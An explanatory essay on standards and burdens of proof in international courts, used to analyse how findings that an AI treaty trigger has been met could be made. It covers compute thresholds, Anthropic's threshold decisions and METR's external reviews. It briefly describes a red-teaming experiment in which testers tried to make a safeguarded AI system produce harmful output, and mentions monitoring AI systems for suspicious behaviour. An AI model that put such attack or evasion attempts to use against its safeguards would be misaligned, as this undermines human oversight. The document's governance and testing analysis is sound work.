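# Standards of proof in international courts and tribunals as models for findings that an AI trigger has been met

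## Burdens and standards of proof in international proceedings

A standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker must be before treating a disputed fact as proved. Domestic courts usually apply a lower standard in civil disputes and a higher one in criminal trials. International courts, trade panels, arbitral tribunals and United Nations inquiries also need standards of proof, but they work under harder conditions. The evidence is often in the accused state's territory, the tribunal has no police to collect it, and the governments involved may deny the facts, hide them or dispute the science.

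Anyone administering an international AI agreement could face similar difficulties. Some proposals would require the parties to halt or restrict the training of advanced AI models once a stated condition holds, such as a model having a named dangerous capability. Such a condition is an AI trigger, and the formal decision that it holds is a trigger finding. A decision-maker could cause a wrong halt by making the finding when the condition does not hold, or leave a missed trigger by failing to make it when the condition does. Lawyers have well-developed terms for discussing how much evidence such a finding should require, but no agreed answer.

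### The vocabulary of proof

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord keeps €800 of the deposit, alleging that the tenant scorched the kitchen worktop. The tenant denies it, and the two take the dispute to an adjudicator.

The landlord alleges the damage, so the landlord bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove a fact and to lose on that point if the proof fails. If neither side has any evidence, the tenant gets the money back. International courts follow the same principle that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, but there are exceptions. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, a doctoral thesis on the International Court of Justice (ICJ), notes that legal systems sometimes reverse the burden where the other party can obtain the evidence much more easily.

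The burden consists of two duties. The duty to persuade the adjudicator stays with the landlord throughout, while the duty to produce evidence can move to the tenant. When the landlord hands over photographs of the scorched worktop dated the day the tenant left, the landlord may have a prima facie case, meaning evidence sufficient to win unless the other side effectively answers it. If so, the tenant has to produce evidence in response, such as an electrician's note about a faulty hob. If the note leaves the adjudicator undecided, the landlord loses, because the landlord still has the duty to persuade.

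The standard of proof sets how convinced the adjudicator must be. In a deposit dispute, it is enough that the tenant more likely than not caused the burn. The same photographs might well be insufficient to convict the tenant of arson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of O. J. Simpson. An American criminal jury acquitted him of murder in 1995, but a victim's family later won a civil suit against him over the same killing.

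A presumption allows the adjudicator to infer one fact from another and treat it as true until someone disproves it. If both parties signed a move-in inventory that lists the worktop as undamaged, the adjudicator will presume that the inventory is accurate, and the tenant has to show otherwise. An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it could have produced. If the landlord filmed the flat before the tenancy and refuses to hand over the film, the adjudicator may conclude that the burn was already there. The inference is weaker if the landlord has a believable excuse, such as a stolen phone.

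The standard of review is how closely a tribunal re-examines someone else's assessment. If a landlord appeals an adjudicator's decision, for example, the judge may look at all the evidence afresh, or may ask only whether a reasonable adjudicator could have reached that decision. Under the second, more deferential standard, the judge may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. A tribunal examining a government's scientific risk assessment is often reviewing the government's assessment, and does not itself decide whether the risk is real.

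### The ladder of standards

Lawyers usually rank the standards of proof by how demanding they are. Commentators, though not courts, assign probabilities to them, and these figures give a rough sense of how far apart the standards are.

| Standard | What it requires | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable information that would lead a prudent person to believe that something happened | No agreed figure |
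| Balance of probabilities (in the United States, preponderance of the evidence) | The fact is more likely than not | Over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | 75–80% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No doubt remains that has a basis in reason | 90–95% or more |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the criminal standard above 95% probability, whereas Bills reports that commentators often assume 90 to 95%, and some go as high as 98%. Most UN inquiries use the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". Lawyers usually rank it below the balance of probabilities, although requiring that a prudent person would *believe* something is hard to reconcile with a probability below 50%.

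Clear and convincing evidence is mostly an American standard. US courts require it in serious civil matters, such as committing someone to hospital against their will. Judges in other common-law countries tend to apply the ordinary civil standard flexibly instead. In a 2008 judgment that Bills cites, New Zealand's Supreme Court held that the required probability stays the same for a serious allegation, but that judges will naturally want stronger evidence before finding that it has been met.

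Judges refuse to state numbers for several reasons. An American appeals court reasoned in 1988 that jurors already know what a reasonable doubt is, and that attempts to define it only "muddy the water". The legal scholar Laurence Tribe feared in 1971 that jurors given a formula would see their task as mechanical and lose sight of its human side. Judges can also rarely measure the probability in question. A particular kitchen fire happens only once, so any figure a judge gave would be a degree of belief, and another careful judge might give a different one.

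A harder problem is that a high probability can rest on the wrong sort of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hypothetical case in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and no one knows which prisoner stood aside. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict any of them. Part of the problem is that the evidence is thin. Bills draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 distinguished the probability of a conclusion from its weight, which is roughly the amount of evidence behind it. A new witness may lower the probability and still add weight. Some scholars reply that a numerical standard can still work if the decision-maker also asks whether the evidence is reasonably complete. That is sensible for most disputes, but it does little to resolve the prisoners' case, where no further evidence exists. Numbers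 are therefore more useful for deciding how high a standard should be than for finding that a party has met it.

### Why international courts have no fixed rule

The International Court of Justice, the principal judicial organ of the UN, hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Its procedure is governed by a treaty, the Statute, and by Rules that the judges adopt themselves. Farnelli (2022) points out in *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* that neither text contains a standard of proof. The Court may also apply general principles shared by national legal systems, but Farnelli considers those systems too different on this subject to provide a common standard. The Court therefore has the power to choose the standard as part of its judicial function.

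Approaches to the standard of proof differ mainly between common-law countries, such as England and the United States, and civil-law countries, such as France and Germany. Common-law judges treat standards as thresholds, with a higher one for criminal cases than for civil cases, a practice that developed partly to guide lay juries. In the civil-law tradition, professional judges weigh the evidence freely and ask whether they are themselves convinced. Under the French code of criminal procedure, the only question is whether those deciding have an "intimate conviction" of guilt. Scholars from this tradition seldom write about a standard of proof. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Bills cites empirical research in which the two approaches did not lead to markedly different outcomes. Still, judges from both traditions sit on the ICJ, and they will find it easier to agree that evidence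 is insufficient than on what would have been sufficient.

Terms borrowed from national law add to the confusion. The European Court of Human Rights requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but its judges explained in 2016 that they had never meant to adopt the standard used by national criminal courts.

The best-known complaint about the gap comes from the *Oil Platforms* case. United States forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in October 1987 and April 1988, and Iran sued under a 1955 treaty between the two countries. The United States defended the attacks as necessary for its security. The Court examined this as a claim of self-defence, which depended on whether Iran had first attacked the tanker *Sea Isle City*, which was hit by a missile, and the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, which was damaged by a mine. In 2003 the Court held that the United States had the burden of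 proving an armed attack and had not met it. It called the evidence on the missile insufficient and the evidence on the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran's own claim failed on other grounds.

The British judge Rosalyn Higgins voted with the majority, but in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) she objected that the Court had nowhere explained what standard of proof the United States had to meet. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a dispute between the United Kingdom and Albania over mines that damaged British warships, the Court had referred to "conclusive evidence" and to a degree of certainty. In *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for armed rebels, it had only called the evidence on various points insufficient. Higgins found nothing to guide a state preparing its case beyond a general agreement that graver charges require more confidence. Other tribunals, including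 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, had addressed the question in detail.

The mine illustrates the problem. Comparable mines moored in the same area bore serial numbers matching those of other Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian vessel. Higgins thought this evidence weighty on any test, yet the Court spent only one paragraph on the mines and fifteen on the conflicting evidence about the missile. The United States might well have proved the point on a balance of probabilities, but might not have under something close to the criminal standard. Higgins took no position on whether the Court's conclusion was wrong, but complained that no reader could know why the judges had reached it.

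Two decades later, Bills measured how often the Court does what Higgins had asked for. She searched every contentious case on the Court's website up to 25 June 2025 for explicit or implied standards of proof, and counted 75 judgments on the merits, which decide whether the claim itself is proved.

| Treatment of the standard of proof | Judgments (of 75) |
|---|---|
| A separate heading on proof | 3 |
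| An explicit standard | 4 |
| A reason for using a particular threshold | 5 |
| Looser wording, such as "sufficient" evidence | 41 |
| No discernible reference to any standard | 31 |

The categories overlap, so the figures add up to more than 75. The Court named its standard of proof in about one in twenty merits judgments, and in two out of five it gave no indication of applying one.

The most common word, "sufficient", also has no stable meaning. Bills found that in ordinary disputes over a state's responsibility for a breach, it demands convincing evidence, whereas in boundary disputes it is closer to a balance of probabilities. All four judgments with an explicit standard concern grave charges, for which the Court has developed its strictest formula, fully conclusive evidence. Bills attributes this pattern to deference, with judges showing more restraint the more a finding would hurt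 a state. This part of the thesis is more tentative than the count, because a judgment contains only the reasoning that the judges chose to publish.

Farnelli interprets much the same record more favourably, as a two-step procedure. The Court accepts a fact if one side offers evidence for it and the other offers none against it. Where the evidence conflicts, the judges weigh it, and they require more proof when the charge is exceptionally grave. This pattern fits many cases but, as Farnelli concedes, it fits *Oil Platforms* poorly, because the Court there did not treat an alleged armed attack as the kind of charge that had required a high degree of certainty in *Corfu Channel*. A pattern that scholars can reconstruct afterwards is also of limited use to a government that must decide now what evidence to collect.

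### Setting a standard from the costs of error

Where no rule fixes the standard of proof, decision theory can help work out what it should be from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the alleged fact is true, *W* the harm from a wrong positive finding, and *M* the harm from a missed one.

A decision-maker who makes the finding will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. One who declines to make it will have missed a true fact with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pM*. Making the finding is the cheaper course when

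(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*.

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *W* < *p*(*W* + *M*), and therefore

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. If they are equally bad, it is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. If a missed finding is nine times as bad as a wrong one, so that *M* = 9*W*, the threshold is *W*/(10*W*), or 10%. Reversing the ratio, so that *W* = 9*M*, gives 9*M*/(10*M*), or 90%, which is close to the criminal standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrong finding is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

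If the threshold is 10%, about nine in ten of the findings that a decision-maker makes at just over that level will be wrong. The rule still favours making them, because the one correct finding prevents at least as much harm as the nine wrong ones cause.

The derivation leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, but the formula keeps its form if each mistake is measured against what the right decision would have brought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a 90% standard does not produce one false conviction for every nine false acquittals, because the proportion depends on which cases come to court. If the only aim were to minimize the total number of mistakes, the threshold would be 50%.

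Disagreement about the values of *W* and *M* is a more serious obstacle. An accusing state and an accused one will set them differently, and so would governments comparing a wrong halt of AI training with a missed trigger. Many people also hold that convicting an innocent person violates a right, which no estimate of harm can capture. Even so, the formula makes the disagreement explicit. Under it, someone who insists on 90% certainty is treating a wrong finding as nine times as bad as a missed one, and can be asked to defend that ratio.

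### When a claim has several elements

Most legal claims consist of several elements, and the probability that all of them hold is normally lower than the probability that any one does. To keep the €800, the landlord must prove both that the tenant caused the burn and that a cheaper repair was impossible. Suppose each is 70% likely. If the two are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The landlord has then proved each element on the balance of probabilities, but the claim as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true. Adding more uncertain elements normally lowers the probability further.

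| Probability of each element | Two elements | Three elements | Four elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

Elements are often related, and multiplying their separate probabilities then gives the wrong answer. If the second element is 90% likely once the first is true, the joint probability in the landlord's case rises to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a notorious mistake of this kind, from the trial of a couple for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. The prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the supposed frequencies of six features of the robbers and their car, which gave a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would share them all. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because features such as a beard and a moustache tend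 to occur together.

Common-law courts generally consider a claim proved once the claimant has proved each element, so the landlord would win even though the whole claim is only 49% likely to be true. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued over this result since the 1970s without settling it. The drafters of a new rule can avoid the argument by stating whether the standard applies to each element or to the claim as a whole. With three independent elements, an 80% standard for each element permits a finding when the whole claim is only 51% likely to be true, while an 80% standard for the whole claim would require about 93% on each element.

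## What an AI trigger finding must establish, and how such findings are made today

A trigger finding is another claim with several elements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions a possible rule under which states would restrict any AI system able to carry out cyberattacks by itself at a certain level of skill. Anyone alleging that a model had met such a trigger would need to show which model it was, who controlled it and what it could do. They would also need to show that this ability exceeded the level in the agreement, and whether the model already had it or would gain it only with further training.

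No treaty with an AI trigger is in force, so no international body has made a trigger finding under one. The closest real examples are decisions AI companies have made under their own safety policies. For the rules of evidence a treaty might contain, there are only proposals and some bills written for the United States Congress.

### The facts behind a finding

| Element | Usual evidence | Who holds most of it |
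|---|---|---|
| Which model | Training records, saved copies of the model | The developer |
| In whose hands | Chip registers, company records, intelligence, whistleblowers | The developer, its government and foreign intelligence services |
| With what capability | Evaluations, comparison with human experts, incidents | The developer and any evaluators it admits; some incidents are public |
| Above what line | The wording of the trigger, and measurements of any baseline it refers to | The developer, for the measurements |
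| Now or after further training | Trends in past results, forecasts for the next model | The developer |

If each element were 90% likely and independent of the others, the whole finding would be only 59% likely.

Identifying which model to test can be difficult because developers often have stronger models in-house than those they release. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on progress at the AI company Anthropic, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of improvement had not changed, apart from one jump. The company's internal models contradict that. An inspector who tested only released models might therefore miss a model that meets the trigger.

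Control matters because a treaty binds states, and a state can halt only the training within its reach. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It counts between 50 and 100 existing models above its proposed training limit. Scher and colleagues thought people could be prevented from making large modifications to the ones with public weights, but not from using them.

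One successful demonstration can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failed attempts show only that those testers did not find it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers with strong incentives tried to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases in a total of 3,000 hours, but in an open challenge several people did so within five days. The experiment concerned safeguards, but a search for hidden capabilities has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues add that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test, so a negative result may not stay true.

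Incidents show what AI systems do outside the laboratory, but their causes are often unclear. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, with malicious actors behind 211 of them. It can be hard to tell whether the system, its user or its manufacturer was responsible for the harm. Someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could also stage incidents.

The last element, timing, may be the hardest to prove. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop training before it produces a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control the system's use as well as further training. A trigger that works in time may therefore have to rely on forecasts, for which the evidence is weakest.

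### Counting computation and judging capability

Proof is easier when the trigger is an amount of computation. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Governments would also have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared facility.

These limits fit together. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, a run of 10²² operations would take them

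10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take a hundred times as long, about two years. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips could finish it in a week, however, and an inspector who found the cluster and its logs could do the same sum.

Counting still leaves some room for dispute. The draft has to specify how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, and it reports that confident estimates of training computation are available for only some well-known models, because developers publish so little. Complete records would settle most of these disputes, but not a dispute over whether a model is dangerously capable.

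However, computation is only a proxy for what governments fear. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would reach a capability that had once required 2.7 × 10²⁵, so officials relying on a fixed limit would miss triggers. To prevent this, the draft restricts research into better algorithms and allows officials to lower the limit. A limit low enough to be safe will also cover harmless projects, so the draft allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

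Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability itself, but they chose to limit computation because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Finke sees the same trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification, and points out that no one has yet defined capability levels that would withstand developers' attempts to get around them.

The MIRI draft's computation limits nevertheless include a capability trigger. If monitoring of an approved run "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agreement's technical agency may pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until the agency considers it safe to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome" or specify how clear the signs must be. The United States and China could each veto the agency's decision.

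### Anthropic's threshold decisions

Anthropic's safety policy links precautions to capability thresholds, so the company has had to make something like trigger findings about its own models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic acted because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, although it had been able to do so for earlier models. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

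Anthropic in effect reversed the burden of proof by presuming the capability present unless the evidence showed otherwise. This is sensible when a mistake leads only to some extra security and some wrongly blocked requests, because the error-cost rule then requires only a low probability that the capability is present. A wrong halt would be far more damaging, and a treaty that required developers to rule out every dangerous capability might halt nearly all frontier training.

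A later decision concerned the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of that pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would without significant help from AI. The company must "observe or expect" the doubling. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. The policy thus requires different degrees of confidence in different elements but attaches no probabilities to them.

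Those differences matter when the evidence is close to the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up the company's progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

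The nonprofit evaluator METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A finding that the trigger had been met in July would therefore satisfy a standard that required only a plausible case, but not the balance of probabilities.

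Anthropic changed its position in the autumn, while preparing to sell shares to the public. It warned in a securities filing on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and declared in an amended version on 10 November that it had. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, it had published an assessment of its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold but called this judgement uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

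This finding is a forecast, which is useful because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But it did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also did not state how confident it was, so the standard of proof it applied is unknown.

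The consequences of the finding are also fairly mild. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and report on its progress, among other steps. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A company can reasonably take the milder steps based on a forecast, but governments asked to halt training in several countries would probably want to see the forecast before acting.

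### Checking a finding from outside

METR has examined Anthropic's claims in two ways, one similar to reviewing a decision and the other to making one afresh. It took the first approach in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR (2026) mainly assessed whether the report supported its own conclusion that the risk was low, and found that it did not do so adequately. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. It also noted that the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

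METR gathered its own evidence for its assessment of acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay METR.

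The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities.

| Estimate of the current pace | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

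If the threshold is two, a doubling is about as likely as not on the index alone, which falls short of clear and convincing evidence. The baselines also differ, since METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses a pace without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping in the earlier period, METR's figure understates the acceleration that counts under the policy. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the finished assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

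METR had better evidence than the index, but the public cannot see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence behind the finding Anthropic announced five days later.

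An adverse inference would be hard to justify here, since METR saw the material and Anthropic had a believable reason for keeping it from competitors. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the material, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. As one protection, the terms of access let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. Treaty inspectors could work on similar terms, but a government accused of breaking an agreement would have more to gain from redacting than a company that was itself about to announce the finding.

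### Who would have to prove what

Neither the MIRI draft nor Finke's proposal names a legal standard of proof. The MIRI draft uses a few phrases about evidence, which vary with the decision.

| Decision under the MIRI draft | Who decides | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run between the two limits | US and Chinese inspectors | That the training code uses only approved techniques |
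| Switch off AI chips | The technical agency | That current checks cannot give "sufficient assurance" against prohibited use |
| Inspect a suspected site | The Executive Council, by consensus | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities |
| Find a violation | The Executive Council | Not stated |
| Take military or other protective action | Any party to the agreement | "Credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence |

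The developer bears the burden of proof in the first two decisions. Anyone planning a run between the limits must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and the agency may refuse the run if it isn't given enough access. Doubts about how an operator is using its chips also count against the operator.

The draft does not define the "credible information" an accusing state needs, but it sounds like a low standard, suitable for a decision to look further. However, the Executive Council would act by consensus and initially consist of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The quality of the evidence could therefore be almost irrelevant for the two countries that matter most. A finding of a violation would presumably also need consensus. A state must answer a complaint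 within five days, but the draft does not specify who bears the burden of proof if the answer is unsatisfactory.

The draft's most important rule on proof, found in its definitions, is that AI development exceeding the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at creating superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would be nearly impossible to prove that aim from a training run, or to prove in advance that the run would succeed. With the presumption, the accuser only has to show that the run exceeded the limits without authorisation, and who was responsible. The draft gives the accused no way to rebut the presumption, even by proving that the model was harmless.

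The presumption is more troubling when combined with the article on protective actions. A state with credible evidence of an unauthorised run above the limit can presume the forbidden aim, and may then sabotage or bomb the data centre if this is necessary and proportionate. The draft describes such action as a last resort, normally after measures such as sanctions, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. Even so, the attacking state is the first to judge its own evidence. International courts tend to require more proof for graver charges, but here a fairly low standard can justify the use of force. The drafters could defend this with the error-cost rule, since they believe a missed trigger could lead to human extinction. But attacking a nuclear-armed state over a misread training run could also be catastrophic, and the rule has to account for that risk too.

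Other proposals place the burden differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which development above a computation threshold would require audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. Crossing the threshold only brings a developer under scrutiny, while the decision to pause depends on judgement. "Unacceptable" describes how large the risk must be, but not how sure the institutes must be of its size.

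Finke considers how to decide, when an agreement ends, whether governments can safely relax a limit on computation. One option is a council of experts that would estimate the likelihood of human extinction with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept its answer, since they may weigh the risks differently or be more or less cautious. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. During those years, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to relax it. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by the end, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end, so the burden then seems to shift to those who want to keep the restrictions.

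Who must act first affects what happens when the evidence is uncertain. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a US bill that is not law, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The developer would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied, so uncertainty would tend to delay release. Requiring prior approval does not by itself determine how strong the developer's evidence must be.

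Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress that would put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill set no standard of proof, an American court would probably apply the ordinary civil one, the balance of probabilities. The requirement that the risk be imminent would be harder to meet. Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on an acceleration it only expects, but a government relying on a similar forecast might well lose in court.

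## Genocide at the International Court of Justice: fully conclusive evidence

In its first case, *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ required a high degree of certainty for a grave charge but allowed a state without access to the evidence to rely more freely on inference. Both ideas reappear in the Court's genocide cases, where it developed the standard of fully conclusive evidence. Until November 2026, no claim that a state had itself committed genocide had met that standard.

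### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. More than forty sailors died. The United Kingdom alleged, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer, who testified that he had seen sailors loading mines onto two Yugoslav minesweepers shortly before the explosions. The Court held that such a grave charge against a state required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

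The Court then considered whether Albania had known about the mines, regardless of who laid them. The judges held that Albania's control of its waters alone neither proved knowledge nor shifted the burden of proof. They added that because such control keeps outsiders away from the evidence, the victim state should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

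The Court inferred from two groups of facts that Albania knew about the minefield. First, Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, yet after the explosions it neither warned ships nor investigated who had laid the mines. Second, naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

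This concession changed the kind of evidence the United Kingdom could use, but not how convincing it had to be, since the inferences still had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt". The United Kingdom did not prove everything it had alleged, because it could not show who had laid the mines. It won by showing that Albania knew of them and gave no warning, which was enough for responsibility.

The British government refused, on grounds of naval secrecy, to produce orders that the Court had requested. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed. From the start, then, the Court readily drew inferences from circumstances but was cautious about drawing them from a party's refusal to produce evidence.

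### Bosnia v. Serbia

Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Green (2026) points out in *Genocide, in all the circumstances* that a government is unlikely to declare such an intent. An accuser therefore nearly always has to infer it from what the government's forces did.

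Bosnia and Herzegovina sued in 1993, during a war in which Bosnian Serb forces supported by Belgrade were killing and expelling the country's Muslims. Bosnia argued that the balance of probabilities should apply because the case concerned a breach of a treaty, not a crime. Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2007 the Court adopted a standard much closer to Serbia's.

| Question | The Court's answer in 2007 |
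|---|---|
| Who must prove a fact? | The party asserting it (paragraph 204) |
| Did genocide take place? | The evidence must be "fully conclusive", and the Court "fully convinced" (paragraph 209) |
| Is the state responsible for the acts? | The same standard (paragraph 209) |
| Did the state fail to prevent or punish genocide? | Proof "at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" (paragraph 210) |

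The Court did not explain how much the last two standards differ. "A high level of certainty" sounds a little less strict than "fully conclusive", but no one could tell from the judgment whether particular evidence would satisfy one and not the other.

Bosnia also asked the Court to order Serbia to produce the full minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, which directed the army. Serbia had supplied the minutes to the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the public copies had passages blacked out. Bosnia argued that Serbia's refusal to produce the full text should shift the burden of proof. Serbia replied that the blacked-out passages contained military secrets.

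The Court refused to order production of the documents, noting that Bosnia had extensive other evidence, especially from the criminal tribunal. It also did not shift the burden of proof. It wrote that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions, but never said what conclusions, if any, it drew. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that the documents would probably have clarified both the intent behind the killings and Serbia's part in them. His objection is strong, because the Court had the power to order production and chose not to use it. Bosnia therefore could not see the records of the body it accused, which is the position *Corfu Channel* was meant to relieve.

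The Court decided most of the case on intent. It found overwhelming evidence of mass killings and abuse in towns and detention camps across Bosnia, but was not convinced that the perpetrators had meant to destroy the Muslims as a group. Bosnian Serb leaders wanted a larger Serb state, and they could achieve that by driving Muslims out. In paragraph 373, the Court held that to prove genocidal intent, a pattern of conduct had to be one that "could only point to" that intent.

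The Court found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing the town in July 1995. An aim of expelling Muslims does not explain why soldiers would kill thousands of prisoners they could have expelled. The Court also had firmer evidence for Srebrenica, because the criminal tribunal had already found, in trials that applied the criminal standard of proof, that the killings were genocide. The tribunal had convicted no one of genocide for events elsewhere in Bosnia.

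Even so, Bosnia failed to prove that Serbia had directed the killings, or had knowingly helped people who were about to commit genocide. Serbia was responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and to punish its perpetrators. The duty to prevent arises once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and could hardly have been unaware of that risk once those forces decided to take Srebrenica.

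The difference in result probably owes little to the softer wording of paragraph 210, because a risk is much easier to prove than a plan under any standard. Bosnia lost when it had to prove that Serbia knew genocide was coming, but won when it had to prove only that Serbia should have seen a serious risk.

### The only reasonable inference

Taken literally, the 2007 test was almost impossible to satisfy, because a pattern of killings nearly always has another conceivable explanation. Croatia objected to the test's strictness in its case against Serbia over the war that began in 1991. In its 2015 judgment, the Court replied that reasonableness had always been implicit in the test. An accuser can prove genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct if that intent is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". Judges can therefore disregard far-fetched alternatives, but one reasonable alternative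 is enough to defeat the claim.

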